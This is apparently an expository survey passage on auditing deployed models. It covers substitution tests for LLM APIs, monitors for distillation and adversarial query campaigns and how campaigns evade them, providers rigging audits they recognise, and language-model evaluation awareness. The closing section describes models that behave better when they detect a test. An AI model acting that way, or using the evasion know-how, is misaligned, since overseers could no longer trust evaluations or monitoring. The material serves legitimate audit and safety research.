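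Independent models can also be more alike than these were. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Holmes* that ownership tests can misjudge an innocent model whose training data resembled the owner's, because both models learn the same common features. Many developers now build image models by fine-tuning the same public model, such as CLIP, on their own data. Zhu and colleagues try to isolate the common features by training a comparison model that keeps them but loses those specific to the owner's data. With any method, the tester should measure the rate of false accusations on independent models that share the suspect's starting point and were trained on similar data. If she tests 100 of them and accuses none, the true rate is probably below 3%.

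The accuser may also be dishonest. An adversarial example made against one model often fools others, so an accuser can choose inputs on which nearly every model makes the same mistake and then claim that any of those models is a copy. *FIT-Print* (2025) points out that registering the inputs with a trusted third party doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can register misleading inputs before the other model exists. A judge should therefore run the accuser's inputs on independent models that the accuser did not choose.

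### Testing which language model a service runs

A language model normally picks its words at random, so two honest answers to one prompt will usually differ. To identify the model, a tester has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Their measure of similarity, $k(y,y')$, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is

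$$D=\mathbb E[k(y_1,y_2)]+\mathbb E[k(z_1,z_2)]-2\,\mathbb E[k(y,z)],$$

where the $y$ are reference answers and the $z$ come from the service.

For one-word answers, $k$ is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the reference says "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.5. If the service says "red" 90% of the time and "blue" otherwise, two of its answers match with probability 0.82, and one from each source matches with probability 0.5. The distance is $0.5+0.82-1=0.32$. It would be zero if the service also said each word half the time. The tester can check whether a measured distance could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and counting how often the resulting distance is at least as large.

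The test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models at a false-positive rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The alterations included quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so the text can be recognised later. The test can also check whether a service has changed without a trusted copy of the model, because the tester can use the service's earlier answers as the reference. In one experiment, it detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples.

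In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its answers were less varied than the reference model's. A different setting for randomness could cause this without any change of model, so a failed test isn't evidence of fraud. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

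### Honest differences that look like substitution

Honest services may use different temperatures, exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add their own system prompts. They may also quantise the model, and whether an 8-bit version still counts as the advertised model depends on what the provider promised. Even at a temperature of zero, a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. Gao and colleagues allowed for differences in precision by flagging a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. This prevents some false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

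The allowance costs more when the provider substitutes only some answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for it. The auditor runs the claimed model herself and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the service. A token's surprisal is $s_t=-\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the claimed model gave it. If $H_t$ is the surprisal the model would expect at that point and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance, the score for an answer is

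$$z=\frac{\sum_t(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}.$$

An answer with a total surprisal of 38, where the model expected 20 with a standard deviation of 5, scores 3.6.

A higher temperature raises the scores of all the answers, while dilution adds a few answers that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero, recalculates them, and counts the scores still above 3. She compares the count with a threshold from her own runs of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

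Audits of 200 requests raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on 26 services that appeared honest. The table shows how often the audits detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers from Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
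| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute from two sources, so its settings can matter as much as its identity. Doubling the number of requests left the 0% unchanged. Under the same allowance for honest configurations, neither Model Equality Testing nor a rank-based test detected any of the main substitutions at 10% with short answers. The rank-based test checks where the service's answer falls among about 100 answers from the auditor's copy. The comparison comes from the company that developed the best-performing method, and the company had to adapt the other two.

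These calculations require the model's weights, so an auditor can't use them to check a service that claims to run GPT or Claude. If a provider shared the random seed it used to pick each word, the auditor could remove one source of uncertainty. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such checks from tests that only compare distributions. All these tests assume that the provider doesn't recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with the real model.

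### Audits of resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that sell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developers don't. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers using LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

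At 11 of the 24 endpoints, each a reseller's version of one model, LLMmap's closest match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On test endpoints that the researchers set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one false alarm would be expected if all 24 resellers' endpoints served the advertised models. But only three of the test endpoints did so, and a reseller's unusual settings could cause more errors. In four of the 11 mismatches, the match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. LLMmap may therefore have misidentified some of the models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match to another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

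A correct match doesn't guarantee quality either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. A customer who depends on medical answers should test those directly, even when the fingerprint matches.

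*KBF* (2026) tests endpoints with questions about obscure facts, chosen because the official model answers them consistently and, where useful, a cheaper model answers them differently. It flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints and none of 16 controls that really ran the reference model. With only 16 controls, the false-positive rate could be as high as 17%, which would produce about five false alarms among 28 honest endpoints. The result justifies investigating the seven flagged endpoints further, but not accusing all of them.

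False alarms also build up when a customer tests the same service repeatedly to catch silent changes. A daily test with a false-positive rate of 1% will raise three or four false alarms a year. If she repeats each failed test with new answers and acts only when both fail, she will act on a chance false alarm about once in 27 years. Repeating the test won't rule out a legitimate cause such as new hardware, because that would affect both tests.

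## Detecting hostile queries and limiting what they learn

A provider has a record of every query sent to its model, including those from people trying to fool or copy the model. The provider can look for hostile queries and block the accounts that send them, or it can return less information with every answer to limit what attackers learn. Both defences also affect honest users, who may be blocked by mistake or get less useful answers.

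### Checking one query

The narrowest check looks at each query by itself. It works best when a query openly asks for something the provider wants to withhold, such as a language model's hidden reasoning, because a classifier can learn to recognise such requests. Most probing samples don't stand out. A photograph with slightly altered pixels looks ordinary, and so does a maths problem whose answer will be used to train a rival model.

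An image classifier's scores can help detect attackers. If the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, the image is close to the decision boundary, where label-only attacks search. Some ordinary images are also close to it, so a single one is not grounds for suspicion. Suppose 2% of ordinary images are this close. An honest account that sends 200 images will send about four of them on average, and only about one honest account in 67,000 will send 15 or more by chance. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes an earlier method that flags accounts for sending unusually many such images, but objects that an attacker who has reached the boundary has probably almost succeeded already. Honest accounts also differ more than the calculation assumes. A customer who photographs crossbred dogs, for example, may send many ambiguous images.

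Some tests use so few queries that there is almost nothing to detect. A membership test can work with one query per record, and an adversarial example built on a public model may succeed the first time someone sends it. The provider has to defend against these tests through how it trains the model, for example by limiting overfitting.

### Checking an account's history

Stateful detection spots an attack from the pattern of many queries rather than from a single one. It suits image classifiers because an attack on one may send tens of thousands of images, each slightly changed from an earlier one. In an early version from 2020, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the provider measures how close each new query is to earlier ones from the same account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) lists PRADA, a 2019 method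 by Juuti and colleagues, among the defences against model extraction that look for unusual queries one account at a time.

Blacklight compares each query with every user's earlier queries, so it can connect similar images from different accounts. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most tiny changes. If it rounds to the nearest 50, for example, brightness values of 103 and 105 both become 100. It then moves a small window across the image and, at each position, computes a hash, a short code that stays the same if the window's contents do. An image that differs from an earlier one in a single patch shares most of its hashes with it. Blacklight looks up the hashes in a database of past queries and flags the image if enough of them match.

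Adaptive attackers, who design their queries to evade the detector, have since made these early methods less effective. Judging queries by similarity alone also causes false alarms. For example, a provider would block a security camera that sends thousands of nearly identical frames a day.

The defense in the 2026 paper on stateful detection keeps a similarity check but adds randomness that outsiders can't see. It then examines how the scores of similar queries change over time. An attacker chooses each query using the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to follow a pattern. During an attack, the probability of the correct class might fall from 0.91 to 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79, while images from a camera pointed at a parked car might score 0.91, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.92. The provider can run this check even if it returns only labels, because it still has the scores.

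In tests with four attacks, including HopSkipJump and Square Attack, the method's true-positive rate reached 100%, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%. The paper reports 97% and 42% for existing detectors. That is a large improvement, but at a 6% rate, a service with thousands of customers would still flag too many innocent query sequences. The method also assumes that scores from innocent sequences don't depend on one another over time, which may not hold for a camera that films a car driving slowly away.

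### Looking for accounts that move together

Someone who wants to copy a language model needs varied queries, not near-identical ones, and can divide them among many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000. Providers first try to link such accounts through payment, network and device data. If that fails, they can only examine the content of the queries.

Khilar's October 2026 preprint studies how much a provider can learn from this content. Khilar, an independent researcher and the only author, used public logs of ChatGPT conversations rather than a provider's own records. The logs identify users only by encoded IP addresses, so the study treats each address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about one million user messages from 56 weeks, then ran the finished version once on 17 later weeks not used to design it.

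To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of a week's accounts with colluders, which are accounts controlled by one copier. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, but each sent only as many as a typical user, so the monitor had to detect them as a group.

It starts by converting each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To summarise the queries $x_1,x_2,\dots$ from account $a$, it calculates

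$$\rho_a(\omega)=\sum_i e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega\cdot\varphi(x_i)},$$

where $\varphi(x_i)$ is a query's embedding and $\omega$ is a random direction. Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on the query's topic. If 30 queries share a topic, their arrows line up and the sum has a length of nearly 30. If the topics are unrelated, most of the arrows cancel and the length is typically about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5. The monitor repeats this for many directions to build a fingerprint of the account's interests.

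Next, it compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks. It subtracts the average for the same number of ordinary queries, then rescales the result by how much ordinary traffic varies. An account therefore doesn't look unusual just because it asks about a popular topic.

The monitor then looks for accounts that deviate from past traffic in the same direction. If $y_a$ is account $a$'s deviation, after removing the average deviation for that week, the similarity of two accounts is the cosine

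$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert}\quad\text{for } a\neq b,\qquad R_{aa}=0.$$

Setting $R_{aa}$ to zero prevents one person who asks only about chemistry homework from dominating the result. The top eigenvector of this matrix gives the most weight to a set of accounts that deviate together, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly they deviate together. Leaving noise aside, $k$ accounts with a cosine of $c$ between every pair have an eigenvalue of $(k-1)c$. Many weakly similar accounts can therefore stand out more than two accounts with identical interests. For example, the eigenvalue is 9.8 for 50 accounts with a cosine of 0.2, but only 1 for the identical pair.

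The accounts with the most weight become the candidate group. The monitor gives the group a high score if its queries share a broad topic without being near-copies of one another. Innocent groups often send near-copies because people paste the same template.

Finally, the monitor needs a threshold for the score. It calculates the same score for whole past weeks and sets the threshold so that about 1% of those weeks score above it. Shuffling accounts from different weeks to create artificial "innocent" weeks would remove the coordination that real users show. Hundreds of students may send the same problem on the night before a deadline, and the threshold has to allow for them. Fixed thresholds raised too many false alarms. When Khilar set them once on early weeks, they raised alarms in 12% of later campaign-free weeks instead of the intended 1%.

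### What the monitor caught

The table shows results from the 17 unseen weeks for three versions of the monitor. The original version chose its candidate group without the cosine step. Hollowed selection is the version described above, and the third version checks up to 20 groups instead of one. The plain campaign consisted of computer-generated maths problems. For comparison, Khilar simulated innocent users testing the model from ten or three accounts on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

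| Version | False alarms | Plain campaign | Benchmarking, 10 accounts | Benchmarking, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 97% | 93% |

The monitor caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of campaign-free weeks (roughly one week a year). In the development weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time had caught essentially none. But benchmarking set off the original version in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as a campaign did, and results were no better in the unseen weeks. The monitor detects groups of accounts that shift towards the same topic but doesn't identify their reasons, so a company comparing models before buying one or an outside safety evaluator could trigger it.

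When the original version raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it listed were colluders, but the list contained only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. An alarm is therefore a starting point for an investigation. If the provider already knows some of the accounts from payment data, it can use the similarities to look for the rest. Starting from 30% of the colluders, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them, though with thresholds set on the test data and the campaign's size known in advance.

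The high detection rates depend on colluders making up a large share of the accounts. They made up 14% to 50% in the main tests, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns without raising too many false alarms. In one set of tests, the original version's detection rate fell from 100% to zero as the share dropped from 20% to 0.5%. The true group of colluders would still have scored above the threshold, but the monitor no longer selected the right accounts to score.

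Seventeen weeks is also a small sample, so even a monitor that catches the campaign in all 17 could have a true detection rate as low as 84%. The logs come from people chatting with a model, while copiers usually send their queries through a programming interface, where automated customer traffic may look quite different. Khilar did take unusual care with the available evidence. Of 184 predictions recorded before the experiments, 74 were wrong, and the published code includes all of them.

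### Why ordinary users set the limit

Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only when it looks more coordinated than every innocent group active that week. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. If false alarms are allowed in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, no monitor can catch the campaign with a probability above $\alpha/\pi$. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\pi=5\%$, that limit is 20%. Khilar recommends that providers first measure how coordinated their ordinary traffic is, which they can do before they see a campaign. By one measure, this coordination doubled between two periods of the same public logs.

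If the campaign differs from ordinary traffic even slightly, the provider can gather evidence over several weeks. The average time it needs is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks, where $D$ is the average evidence that one week provides, measured as the relative entropy between the scores with and without a campaign. For $\alpha=1\%$, a $D$ of 0.5 means about nine weeks, and a $D$ of 0.25 means about 18.

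Waiting for stronger evidence gives the copier more data. Khilar trained a very small language model, with 360 million parameters, on the answers a campaign would collect. The model's score on GSM8K rose by 8.8 points after training on one week of answers and by 12.7 points after three weeks. A monitor that raises an alarm the first time a week exceeds the threshold typically caught a plain campaign after one week, but it also raised an alarm in about a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, typically took three weeks. By then the model had made most of the 15.9-point gain it would get from 10,000 answers, or about six weeks of queries.

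Khilar also tested campaigns designed to evade the monitor. Those that evaded every version of it improved the student's score by at most 4.4 points from 3,000 answers, compared with 10.4 for a plain campaign, so evasion reduced the benefit by at least 58%. The evidence for that figure is thin, because it comes from one student model and one benchmark, where 4.4 points is only about 18 of the 400 test problems. Evasion did not reduce the benefit for a student that already had the skill and only needed to learn the expected form of the answers.

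The provider also has to keep campaigns out of its record of ordinary traffic. If more than 1% of the past scores come from undetected campaigns, those campaigns can set the threshold, and later ones will look normal. In the unseen weeks, this contamination reduced hollowed selection's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older records and checking whether the thresholds drift upwards.

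### How many flagged accounts are guilty

A false alarm about an account is more serious than one about a week, because it may cut a customer off from a service she depends on, rather than just take up some staff time. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are colluders, and a detector that judges accounts one by one catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 45 colluders and about 1,000 of the 99,950 innocent accounts, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts will be colluders.

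| False-positive rate | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 45 | 5,997 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all 50 colluders at a false-positive rate of 1%, the colluders' share of flagged accounts would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a provider that banned every flagged account would ban about two innocent customers for each colluder.

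A second source of evidence can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the provider checks the 1,045 accounts flagged at the 1% rate against payment records, and this second check flags 90% of the colluders and 5% of the innocent accounts among them. About 41 colluders and 50 innocent accounts remain, so the colluders' share rises from 4% to 45%. The calculation fails if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, university students who share a network and a payment account might trigger the query monitor when homework is due and also fail the payment check.

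The provider can also experiment. Khilar suggests slowing down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this 12-week test caught every campaign that moved its work. But it would slow service for any innocent customers in the group. It also flagged innocent teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, so human reviewers still need to look at the accounts before the provider bans them.

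A published false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless the provider says what the rate measures. In October, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.1% for its anti-distillation system, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If 0.1% is the chance of wrongly blocking one request, and errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63% chance of at least one block. In practice, the errors would probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles an attack, such as researchers who study how models reason.

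OpenAI and Anthropic both act against large numbers of accounts. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of attacks with other providers. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic combines signals such as similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests, and sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. The Tribune describes a longer campaign, which OpenAI traced to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. It began in early July, and OpenAI fully disrupted it by 28 July. None of these reports gives the share of banned accounts that turned out to be innocent, so they don't show how accurate the bans were.

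### Coarser scores and altered sampling

A provider that can't reliably identify hostile accounts can limit the information it returns to all users. For a classifier, it can round the scores, add noise to them or return only labels. The 2026 paper on stateful detection describes truncated or noisy scores as an easy defence against attacks that use scores to estimate gradients. If a small change to an image moves a probability from 0.912 to 0.909 and the service rounds to one decimal, the attacker sees 0.9 both times.

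Returning coarser scores mostly raises the number of queries an attacker needs. Attacks that use only the predicted labels still work, and an attacker can copy a small model almost exactly from scores rounded to two decimals. A provider that adds noise has to add the same noise every time it receives the same input. Otherwise, an attacker can repeat the query and average the answers to reduce the noise.

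Returning only labels, without scores, may hurt honest users more than attackers. A clinic might want a doctor to review every scan with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but it can't identify those scans from labels alone. An auditor who compares loan applications that differ only in postcode would miss every effect too small to change a decision. Methods that rank inputs by uncertainty also need scores. Many tests for whether a record was in the training data need them too, so hiding scores makes it harder for outsiders to measure how much a model leaks.

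A language model's provider can instead change how the model samples its words. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Halving the temperature changes these to about 91%, 7% and 2%. The training data for a student model built from the answers then contains fewer of the less likely words, but someone who asks for ten story ideas also gets less variety. A customer who compares the service with the original model might conclude that the provider has substituted a different one.

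A gentler defence is to control the random seed. Khilar cites a 2026 method by Diao and colleagues that uses seeds to make answers collected through many accounts less useful for distillation. In a simple design, the provider could calculate the seed from the prompt, so a hundred accounts that send the same prompt would all get the same answer instead of a hundred different samples. Someone who asks once would notice no difference, because each possible answer is as likely as before. However, users couldn't get a second draft by resending a prompt, and testers couldn't repeat a prompt to measure how often a rare behaviour occurs.

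### Hiding the reasoning

Language model providers have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces, and during 2026 they worked to stop people from recovering the full text behind the summaries users see. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and applies bans, usage caps and charges to persistent offenders. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

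OpenAI made similar changes to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese-language report, says that OpenAI trained the models to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers that check both requests and answers. The service also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. In November, OpenAI reported an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards.

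Both results are self-reported, and they measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much reasoning real distillers obtained from its service, and that estimate depends on how many of them tried and whether Anthropic recognised them. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 units of data, all identifiable by the provider. If they now collect 5 units that it can identify and 20 that it can't, it will report a fall of 95% when the true fall is 75%. OpenAI measured how often an attack worked in a test that OpenAI had designed. That figure doesn't depend on identifying real distillers, but it doesn't show how much data they still get, and they may use methods that the test didn't include.

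OpenAI's headline comparison, a fall in success rate from 54.0% to 0.2%, also covers only one of two attacks. The other attack extracts reasoning from the current request, and Asianet Newsable reports that its success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Someone who could use either attack would once have chosen the first and needed about 18,500 attempts to collect 10,000 traces. They would now choose the second and need about 1.1 million. That 60-fold increase is substantial but much smaller than the 270-fold increase the headline comparison suggests. The rates are also averages over six attacking models, as OKDIARIO reports, so the best attacker may have done better. For example, if each model made the same number of attempts and only one ever succeeded, a 0.2% average would mean that model succeeded 1.2% of the time.

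Khilar's small student model gained 15.9 points from 10,000 answers and 7.5 points from 1,000, so a tenth of the data still gave it almost half the gain. These were answers to maths problems rather than reasoning traces, and a larger student learning harder skills may behave differently. But a campaign that began with millions of exchanges could lose 99% of them and still have tens of thousands.

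The protections also burden customers. KultureGeek reports that some developers had to adapt their software to Anthropic's new rules, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. A customer whose harmless request is wrongly blocked may therefore have to pay for an answer she never received. Anthropic says it also turned away significant revenue.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for those tokens and that the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, so hiding it could let a faulty agent run for longer. He accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable. A summary may preserve some of these signs, but customers can't check what it left out without the full text.

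## When the audited party can recognise the test

A provider that can spot an attacker's queries can often spot an auditor's too, and may have reasons to answer the auditor's differently. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. A regulator plans to measure this gap with 100 test applicants from each group, and sends the lender the list in advance. The lender can approve 50 from each group on the list and treat everyone else as before, so the audit finds no gap even though the real one is still 20 points.

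If the regulator draws the 200 applicants at random and keeps their identity secret, the lender can't prepare. The standard error of the measured gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx0.069,$$

or about 7 points. A 20-point gap is nearly three standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect it about four times in five. More applicants would make the secret audit more precise, but a known list of 20,000 would only give the regulator more confidence in a false zero.

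Auditors often can't count on surprise. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. A company may have innocent reasons for such a change, but the researchers still measure something other than what users normally get.

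### Choosing queries that limit later changes

A lender can also answer the audit honestly and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked whether an auditor could choose queries that make her result hold even then. They measure the gap in approval rates, known as demographic parity:

$$\mu(h)=P(h(x)=1\mid A=1)-P(h(x)=1\mid A=0),$$

where $h$ is the model and $A$ is the applicant's group. They assume that the auditor knows the class of models the lender uses, such as all linear classifiers, and how applicants are distributed. The lender may switch to any other model in the class, provided it gives the same answers to the audited inputs. Otherwise the auditor could expose the change by sending them again.

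Here the version space is the set of models the lender could use after the audit. An audit is manipulation-proof to within $\varepsilon$ if every model in that set has a gap within $\varepsilon$ of the auditor's estimate.

For example, suppose the lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a threshold $t$. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. For any $t$ up to 0.8, the approval rates are $1-t$ and $1-1.25t$, so the gap is $0.25t$. The auditor searches for $t$ by bisection. The lender approves a score of 0.5, refuses 0.25 and 0.375, and approves 0.4375, so $t$ is between 0.375 and 0.4375, and the gap is between 9.4 and 10.9 percentage points. She reports the midpoint, 10.2. The lender can move its threshold later, but any threshold consistent with these four answers keeps the gap within 0.8 points of her estimate. She would need to sample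 roughly 8,000 random applicants from each group to get a standard error that small.

With more complicated models, she has to plan several queries ahead. If $V$ is the version space, the number of queries she still needs in the worst case is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V)=1+\min_x\max_y\mathrm{Cost}(V[x,y]),$$

where $V[x,y]$ contains the models in $V$ that answer $y$ to input $x$. The cost is zero once the gaps in $V$ span no more than $2\varepsilon$. At each step she picks the input whose less helpful answer leaves her with the least work. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method has a better worst case, but computing the cost is impractical, so they also designed a faster randomised method. According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the code for their method looks for two models in the version space, one with a large gap and one with a small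 gap, and queries an input on which they disagree. That code handles only two groups.

### Why flexible models defeat the method

The four queries worked because each one ruled out many thresholds. If the lender's model can give any combination of answers, one applicant's result reveals nothing about the next. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculated how far apart the gaps of two models in the version space can then be:

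$$2-(s_A+s_B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. If she queries 100 of 1,000 applicants in each group and finds no gap, the lender could later approve the other 900 in one group and refuse the other 900 in the other. The real gap could therefore be anywhere from −90 to +90 points, a span of 1.8. To guarantee that it stays within 5 points of zero, she would have to query 95% of both groups.

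The formula depends only on the number of applicants from each group, so choosing applicants strategically is no better than choosing them at random. The same is true when the auditor doesn't know the model class, because she can't rule out any combination of answers. Godinot and colleagues also proved a version of this result for models that can fit any answers on an audit-sized sample while staying accurate elsewhere, which they argue is true of large models in current use.

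The experiments covered about 500 settings of four kinds of model on three datasets, querying 10% of each dataset. The possible span rose with the model's flexibility. It came close to the maximum of 2 for the most flexible models on two of the datasets, but stayed very low for linear models on the two larger ones. All the models were small by current standards, but larger models are usually more flexible, so they are unlikely to be easier to audit this way.

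Random sampling still works for measuring the gap on the day of the audit. Godinot and colleagues' result concerns what the lender could do later if it knew which answers to preserve. An auditor who returns with a new secret sample can measure the new gap as accurately as the old one, so for flexible models, repeating the audit is more useful than choosing queries cleverly.

### Checking the answers against private records

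Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study the worst case, in which the lender recognises every test applicant and the auditor can't repeat the audit in secret. The lender receives all the queries at once and alters its answers to look fair. To detect this, the auditor uses a set of records for which she already knows the right decision. She counts how often the lender's answers disagree with her records, and suspects manipulation if the count exceeds a threshold.

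In the opening example, the lender has to change at least 20 of its 200 answers to hide a 20-point gap. Suppose its honest answers would disagree with the auditor's records in 30 cases, and she allows up to 40 disagreements. If all 20 changed answers were originally right, the disagreements rise to 50 and she catches the lender. If only half were right, the changes remove as many errors as they add, and the total stays at 30.

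The records have to be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a lender that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always pick answers that are both plausible and fair, if such answers exist. Records that show no gap between the groups don't help either, because answers altered to look fair won't seem out of place.

The experiments used US census records, to predict who had a job, and photographs of celebrities. Platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between two groups. The auditor's samples contained up to 5,000 records. A large enough sample prevented any concealment when the task was to tell whether someone was smiling, but in the other three cases some concealment remained possible at every size tested. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Employment is harder to predict from census data,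 and a threshold loose enough to allow honest mistakes also allows some deliberate ones. The theory assumes that an honest platform always stays below the threshold, so a real auditor would also need to measure how often she accuses honest platforms.

### When the model itself can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A company recognises a test mainly by who sends it or when it arrives, but a language model may recognise one from its content, so sending the same scenario from an ordinary account doesn't reliably hide the test.

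The simplest measurement is to count how often a model mentions being tested, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls unprompted evaluation awareness. In that study, the UK's AI Security Institute has a language model search the transcripts for such remarks, and people check the ones it flags. The resulting rate is only a lower bound, because models, including reasoning models, can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a finding that models without a separate reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

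Another way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues that did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, compared with 0.5 for guessing. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not consider the possibility unprompted.

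Scores for how well a model recognises tests can also be misleading. *EvalDetectBench* reports that the best wording for asking whether a transcript comes from a test varies between models, and that scores depend on which model generated the transcripts. If one model wrote most of the test transcripts and another wrote most of the real ones, a classifier could score well by recognising the author. Membership inference has the same problem when all the non-members have later dates, because a classifier could separate them from the members by date alone.

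With white-box access, researchers can check whether a model's activations differ between test prompts and real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. This is evidence that the information is present in the model, but a probe alone doesn't show that it affects behaviour.

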